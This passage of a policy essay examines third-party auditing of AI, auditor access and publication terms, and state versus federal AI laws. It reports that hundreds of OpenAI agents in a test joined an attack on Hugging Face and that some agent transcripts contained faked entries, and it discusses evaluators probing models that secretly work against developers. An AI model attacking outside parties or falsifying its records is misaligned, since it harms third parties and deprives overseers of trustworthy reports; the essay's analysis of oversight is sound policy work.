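A legislature that wants to grant immunity should at least require evidence that covers the specific danger and the version that caused the injury, and that shows failure rates low enough for the number of people who will use the product. It should also require auditors to look for deliberate concealment, because immunity gives developers a strong reason to hide problems. These requirements suggest AAL-3 or higher for frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues didn't consider feasible when they wrote.

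The evidence could become strong enough sooner for a product like the driving application. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the application does no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A large fleet could drive that far, but the developer would probably update the software many times before it did.

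## Whether auditors have the access and capacity

Even an auditor with good tests usually needs the developer's cooperation to run them on the right system. The auditor may need access to the developer's models, records and staff, and enough time before a release for someone to fix the problems it finds. It also needs computing power and the freedom to publish its findings.

### What each kind of access reveals

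The table shows what each kind of access could add to an audit of the driving application.

| Access | What the auditor could find |
|---|---|
| The released product | Failures to stop in the tests the auditor runs |
| Earlier and internal versions | A fault that the developer hid with a quick fix before release |
| Internal records | Near misses that the company logged and ignored, or bad results it left out of its report |
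| Staff | What an unclear record means, and which dangers engineers had warned about |
| Time before release | Faults the developer can fix before anyone gets hurt |
| Computing power | Rare failures, and patterns in more records than people could read |

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a frontier model, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that this misses weaknesses in the company's monitoring and harm a model does while the company uses it internally. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The behavior arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model couldn't have caught it.

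Companies can give outside evaluators access before a model is released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for each release.

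Internal records can also change an auditor's view of a company's public claims. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

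### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the outsiders found and the conditions they worked under.

The team consisted of two people from METR and a METR contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16 and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free credits to use its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

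The investigation needed so much computing because it covered about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. Three people couldn't read them all, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI let them process text ten times as fast as its original limit allowed, and switched off safety filters that had been getting in the way. An auditor with the same budget but an ordinary customer account would have struggled to do this work.

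The team's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out this overlap and the free credits. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. It couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. A rival company's model might have been more trustworthy here, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

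OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a much larger set, which METR estimates covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. The extra visits considerably improved the report, but they depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue.

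Problems with the evidence left some questions unanswered. The investigators couldn't test the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. METR found only small, obvious fakes, but couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and a period of less than three weeks. The investigators therefore did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned fixes.

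In a negligence case, the most important questions could be what OpenAI knew or should have known and what precautions it took. A jury would have to consider them, but the report mostly describes what the agents did. OpenAI could truthfully say that outside experts had investigated the incident, and jurors might not realize that those experts hadn't assessed the company's safeguards.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let only 30 appear in the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

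METR stands by those conclusions but admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor can therefore feel pressure to be tactful even when the developer isn't paying a fee.

### The publication terms of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI soon promised something similar. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which can include information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

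On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and uses company equipment and office space. Dmytro Syzov's 2026 article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA gives the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

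A METR report three weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. A judge in a lawsuit might make Anthropic produce the missing evidence under a confidentiality order, but a customer choosing a product can't compel its release.

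OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

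The other two assessors have published more about their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers its team and the areas it will examine, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in some detail. The table compares both pilots with METR's two arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
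|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Transcripts, agents' messages and conversations with staff | OpenAI can redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and limits apply to what staff say |
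| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

The last restriction in the table is serious. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running on an internal model, so Transluce's terms would have barred the investigators from publishing their findings about those agents. They could have shared those findings only with OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

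Under a different restriction in Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep rumors out of reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish when employees are its only source.

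OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke its promise, but he welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily.

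### What state law guarantees

A company that gives an auditor access voluntarily can later withdraw it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties, and its November disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that it will criticize the company despite them. But Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to cooperate.

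California's SB 813 wouldn't guarantee auditors enough access, because an independent verification organization's access depends on what the developer will agree to. The audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 would have entitled auditors to any materials they reasonably needed, and their results would have gone to the Attorney General.

Illinois now requires large frontier developers to give their auditors all reasonably necessary materials. That right is stronger than Transluce's, since OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access. But the Illinois audits mainly check compliance with the law, and the Assembly privacy committee's summary of them doesn't mention interviews, computing power or access to unreleased models. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes a model, but it would be harder to argue that it includes $400,000 in computing credits.

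Under Ohio's bill, a developer that refused to cooperate with an IVO's monitoring would lose its verification and therefore its legal protection. By contrast, if OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for more access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee and report the refusal publicly, but OpenAI loses no legal protection.

One advantage of the voluntary agreements over Illinois law is that METR, Apollo and Transluce can publish their own reports, subject to redaction. Illinois requires only that the developer publish a summary. A state could give auditors both a legal right of access and the right to publish, and let a public official settle disputes over redactions.

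### How many auditors there are

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had named six outside organizations they work with. METR works with both companies, SecureBio and Accenture with Anthropic, and Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire with OpenAI. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The six aren't a complete count of capable auditors, and they aren't interchangeable, because a team that specializes in biological risks can't necessarily judge whether a model is deceiving its developer.

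If six frontier developers each needed a full-time team of six auditors, they would need 36 in total. Even that many could be hard to find, because they would have to understand frontier training, have no stake in the company, and accept what an auditing organization can pay instead of a developer's salary. Reuters reports that negotiators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would help protect trade secrets but make it harder for a small number of experts to cover the industry.

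Professional standards are also at an early stage. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should help readers compare how much freedom different evaluators had, but an evaluator with excellent working conditions can still run poor tests.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Financial auditing has an established set of generally accepted standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so two auditors could use very different methods and both claim to comply.

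### Auditors for ordinary AI products

Most AI products don't need an auditor who can investigate a frontier model. A driving application needs an auditor who understands vehicles and road safety, and a hiring tool needs one who understands statistics and employment law.

People can sometimes find faults in ordinary products without inside access. The committee cites ProPublica's 2016 report that an algorithm for predicting repeat offenses gave Black people higher risk scores than comparable white people. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favored white faces, which Twitter later confirmed. But outsiders may be unable to work out why a system that weighs many factors produced a particular result. An auditor needs the company's data and records to do that.

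Accounting firms may be well suited to the internal-control audits that SB 813 describes because they already know how to sample records and check whether employees follow a procedure. For the driving application, they would still need engineers to judge whether the procedure was any good. These audits should usually cost much less than the Hugging Face investigation because they involve far fewer records. A small company could hardly afford them if they cost as much.

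### Whether legal demand would create a profession

In a letter against AB 1405, trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent." They wanted auditors to hold recognized credentials, have a duty to protect trade secrets, and face legal or professional penalties for misconduct. They also wanted standards that would help courts decide whether to rely on an audit.

By late 2026, METR and the others were examining some of the most advanced models in the world, so the trade groups' description was too harsh if it meant that nobody could do the work. The description was still largely accurate about the profession, because auditors of frontier models had no common credential and each negotiated its own access. California's registration rules should help, but auditors don't have to register until 2029.

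Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that few people will train for a profession before it has customers. Events in late 2026 partly support this, because auditors expanded their work once companies wanted it. But much of that demand came from public alarm and voluntary pledges, so it doesn't show how well a legal requirement would work, and Illinois will be a better test of that.

A legal requirement can also produce many bad audits, as Gujarat's old system for pollution auditors did. A state that requires AI audits could start with ordinary products and internal controls, where accountants and engineers already have much of the skill needed. For frontier models, it could start with a few developers and require them to give auditors access, computing power and enough time, since even three experts with $400,000 in credits needed two return visits to understand one incident.

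## Private verification between state mandates and federal preemption

State audit requirements may not last, because Congress is considering bills that would preempt, or override, some state AI laws.

Supporters of private verification present it as a compromise between state mandates and federal preemption. They argue that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, and that a federal ban on those rules without a replacement would leave dangerous systems unchecked. Licensed verifiers could solve both problems if one verifier could work for several governments, because a developer could then satisfy them all with one set of checks.

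### How bad the patchwork is

The first premise is weaker than it sounds, at least for frontier models. Rep. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the main federal bill, warns of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But Illinois was only the third state to pass a frontier safety law, after California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in definitions, requirements and enforcement.

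Where the laws differ, a developer can often follow the strictest one. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A report within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

State audit requirements are even less of a patchwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that legislators removed audit requirements from earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires audits, starting in 2028.

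The trade group TechNet's 2026 warning about a patchwork concerned a California standard that legislators later dropped, but it also applies to the Ohio and Minnesota bills, which would let each IVO propose its own acceptable level of risk. If four states each licensed three such IVOs, there could be twelve standards. A developer would have to meet only one in each state, but private verification would not by itself make those standards match.

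The second premise is stronger. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing." That is a slight overstatement, because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, so injured people could still have sued for negligence. But they could have sued only after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

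Bullock also describes how federal officials, lacking a law designed for the purpose, used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that Anthropic got no due process.

### Two federal designs

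Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it covered other subjects, such as jobs and education. On July 23 they introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

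| | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs checking | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Audits for those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, plus IVO assessments for those above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
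| How often | Every six months | Audits every year, IVO reports at least every six months |
| Protection from lawsuits | For IVOs, not developers | For IVOs, not developers |
| Effect on state law | Displaces laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Displaces new obligations on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, with no end date |

Both designs would require verification of the largest developers and would give the federal government more control over verifiers than Illinois has. Bullock points out that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, so auditors there may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set rules on auditors' qualifications, conflicts of interest and methods. It could also pay technical experts more than usual federal salaries,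 which would help with the shortage of expertise that Hadfield and Clark describe.

The FRONTIER Act has two levels of checking. A large developer would hire an outside auditor, who needs no federal license, to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO's assessment would cover models that the company uses only internally. Transluce's voluntary agreement with OpenAI lets Transluce study such models but not write about them publicly.

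The IVO would measure the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," meaning that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress would set the outcome, as the theory of regulatory markets recommends, but this outcome is very hard to measure and could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $40 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the IVO put the chance at 6 percent, the model would fail, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is right.

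The bill's rule on revoking licenses is better than Ohio's. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. This resembles the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues modeled, which punishes regulators for what they miss. But IVOs might list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

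An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If state or federal officials thought the developer had redacted too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. But very large developers would still choose their own IVOs, so the main source of capture would remain.

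Enforcement is weakest when an IVO finds a serious problem that isn't yet an emergency. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO or withholding records, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. The Commerce Department might be able to require fixes through regulations. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

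Neither design is law. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act separately. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since July 23. The bill will die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

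### Whether voluntary standards would survive

When the California Senate passed the January 2026 version of SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney said that if Washington preempted state laws regulating AI, standards would be "the only tool" left for making it safe (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*).

He was probably right that voluntary standards would survive preemption. The draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and the FRONTIER Act would displace those that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in certain areas. A voluntary standard does neither, nor does SB 813 as signed, which regulates IVOs and requires nothing of developers.

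A state couldn't avoid preemption just by calling its scheme voluntary. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses that the state had no power to give. If a state called verification voluntary but banned the sale of unverified models, a court would probably treat verification as compulsory.

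States would still have tools other than standards, contrary to McNerney's claim. The table shows how the two federal designs would probably affect other state measures.

| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as signed | Survives | Survives |
| Illinois's compulsory audits | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced |
| Compulsory verification, as California's November 2026 report recommends | Displaced for three years where it covers development | Displaced for catastrophic risks |
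| Ohio's presumption against liability | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Safety rules for children's chatbots | Uncertain | Survive |
| Negligence and product defect claims | Survive | Probably survive |

The answer for Illinois depends partly on the word "new," which the bill doesn't define. Illinois could argue that its audit requirement isn't new, since the governor signed it before Congress acted. Developers could reply that "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires, because the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

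The draft leaves the status of chatbot laws uncertain because it separates developing a model from offering it to the public. A state could clearly require a company to display a crisis hotline. But if the company had to retrain its model to obey a law against encouraging self-harm, a court might decide that the law regulated development. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where that line falls. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by exempting laws that protect minors.

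Ohio's presumption would probably survive federal preemption because it gives developers a defense and does not require them to do anything. A state could therefore lose the power to require audits for catastrophic risks but still reward them by limiting what injured people can recover, which would be an odd result for Congress to intend.

### Whether injured people could still sue

Ordinary injury claims should mostly survive either bill. The draft expressly spared common law remedies, which include most negligence and product defect claims, according to the sponsors' summary. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention these remedies, but it spares generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. Its rules on outside checks and disclosure concern only catastrophic risks, generally those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single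 incident. The pedestrian's family could still sue over the driving application, as could other families over suicides they link to chatbots.

The omission could matter after a catastrophe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding certain "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this blocked his injury claims because a verdict in his favor would have imposed such a requirement.

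The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirement." Victims of a huge cyberattack might argue that a careful developer would have hired a second auditor or warned the public about its model's abilities. The developer could answer that a verdict for the victims would create a new requirement to audit or disclose, which states could no longer impose. The victims should probably win this dispute, because negligence law applies to everyone and the bill leaves such laws in place. Congress could reduce the doubt by restoring the draft's exception for common law remedies.

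Even an express exception to preemption may not save a state claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a car without an airbag, although the federal safety law preserved common law liability. The Court did so because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the claim would have undermined that choice. A developer might similarly argue that state claims should not undermine permission from Congress to use the methods its IVO prefers, but the FRONTIER Act gives the developer much less support than Honda had.

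### The fear that certification will replace regulation

In 2025, consumer and child advocates objected that SB 813 would hand a public responsibility to private bodies. Preemption strengthens that objection, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from responding with stricter audits for catastrophic risks if federally licensed IVOs were lenient.

Bullock opposed the June draft for a related reason, even though he thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. The draft would have blocked state laws through about 2029, and by then more capable models might need rules that nobody could pass in 2026. He preferred "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reports only by enacting its own rules on the same subjects.

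The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this, since it sets federal rules on each of the three subjects it takes from the states. But unlike the draft's preemption, the bill's would not expire after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### From rewarding checks to requiring them

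The debate about private verification began with proposals to reward developers that volunteered for it. By late 2026, much of the debate was about which developers the law should require to undergo it. Fathom and Anthropic both made this shift.

In March 2024, Anthropic expected the law to require some form of third-party testing eventually, but wanted industry, government and academics to experiment first. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. He wanted qualified third parties to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give developers six months to start working with an independent evaluator. The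 Assembly privacy committee quotes all these statements in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813.

OpenAI also backed Illinois's compulsory audits. It favors what it calls "reverse federalism," in which states pass nearly identical laws that together work as a national standard. This would reduce the differences between state laws without waiting for Congress, but only as long as states keep copying each other, and Illinois has already gone beyond California and New York by requiring audits.

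A developer can reasonably prefer mandatory verification to a voluntary scheme. Suppose verification delays each new model by a month. A developer that volunteers loses that month to rivals that don't, but if the law requires verification, they all face the same delay. The largest developers also have the money and staff to handle audits, so a requirement may be relatively less of a burden for them than for smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act limits this advantage by exempting smaller companies from its audits.

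The federal designs also change who gives something up in exchange for developers' cooperation. The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers immunity, so injured people would have given up claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would instead give up some of their power to regulate, because developers would get a single national standard. I think the FRONTIER Act's approach is fairer to injured people, provided that the federal checks work.

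### Whether a safe harbor still has a purpose

The main reason to offer developers legal protection is that they can refuse verification, and making verification compulsory removes that reason. In the earlier example of a $2 million precaution against a $100 million accident, a developer compelled by law takes the precaution with or without immunity. Immunity then only shifts the remaining $2 million of expected loss to victims.

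A legislature might still want to protect developers for other reasons. Engineers may tell an auditor less if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read what they said. The legislature could keep some of those conversations out of court and leave the developer liable for the harm, although even this would hide useful evidence from injured people. Another reason is Dean Ball's complaint that verdicts are unpredictable, which an audit wouldn't resolve because it doesn't settle what reasonable care means. A presumption of reasonable care could make verdicts slightly more predictable and still let a jury hear evidence of carelessness.

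The best remaining use of legal protection is probably to reward developers that go beyond the requirement. California's June 2026 version of SB 813 had an advanced safety standard but gave developers little reason to meet it. A limit on damages could give them a reason, if IVOs could reliably tell which developers deserved it.

The safe harbor in the federal designs protects verifiers rather than developers. The reasoning is similar to the states', because the government can require developers to hire an IVO but can't easily force anyone to become one. A small nonprofit would hesitate to assess frontier models if one mistake could expose it to billions of dollars in claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers wouldn't have to hire IVOs until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so the requirement would never begin if no suitable organization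 applied.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity is still broader than it needs to be. It covers all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model that the IVO assessed, except claims for death or serious injury that result from willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. A careless IVO might lose its license but would owe victims nothing. Capped liability would give it more reason to be careful without exposing it to ruin.

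### One verifier for several governments

The third premise of the middle path is that one verifier can satisfy many governments. An IVO could apply for approval in California and Connecticut, and in Ohio and Minnesota if their bills became law. The states' requirements would still differ. For example, California's law is mostly about internal controls, while Connecticut's pilot uses targets for reducing harm.

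Even so, a shared verifier could save money. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and 60 percent of the work, such as reading records and running tests, is the same everywhere. Four separate audits would cost $8 million, but if one IVO did the common work once and the rest four times, the total would be $4.4 million.

Reciprocity, in which states accept each other's licenses or audits, could save more. No state scheme appears to provide for it yet, though Connecticut's law directs officials to recommend legislation on the subject. Similarly, most states let a certified public accountant from another state practice without a second license, because all states use the same exam and have comparable education and experience requirements. AI auditors have no common exam, so one state can't assume that another has checked the same skills.

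Reciprocity could also spread the weakest standards. If Minnesota had to accept any IVO that Ohio licensed, IVOs would apply wherever licenses were easiest to get, and Minnesota couldn't revoke a license it hadn't issued. States could guard against this by agreeing on minimum requirements first and keeping the right to reject a particular IVO.

Sharing legal protection would be more dangerous than sharing audits. Suppose an IVO verifies the driving application in Ohio and a vehicle running it kills a pedestrian in Pennsylvania. A court would usually apply the injury law of the state where the crash happened, so Ohio's presumption probably wouldn't protect the developer. If Pennsylvania agreed to honor that presumption, an Ohio official's choice of IVOs would help determine whether a Pennsylvania family could recover damages. Pennsylvania could instead let the jury see the Ohio audit and decide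 how much weight to give it.

A federal license would avoid the need for reciprocity, but the FRONTIER Act's licenses cover only catastrophic risks at a few very large developers. Makers of ordinary chatbots and driving applications would still be subject to any rules the states adopted.

### Executive action and the new Congress

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. States kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group's argument that no president or agency can erase a state AI law.

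EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It has little to attack in SB 813, which requires nothing of developers, so Illinois's compulsory audits are a likelier target. The threat of a lawsuit could push cautious states toward voluntary schemes even if the task force never wins a case.

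Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want stronger AI rules but notes that a bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

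The White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies when the June draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but it has wanted preemption for much longer. Democrats could offer some preemption in exchange for mandatory verification, roughly the bargain Obernolte and Trahan struck, but they would have to decide how much state power to give up. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate who still disagreed about preemption in December.
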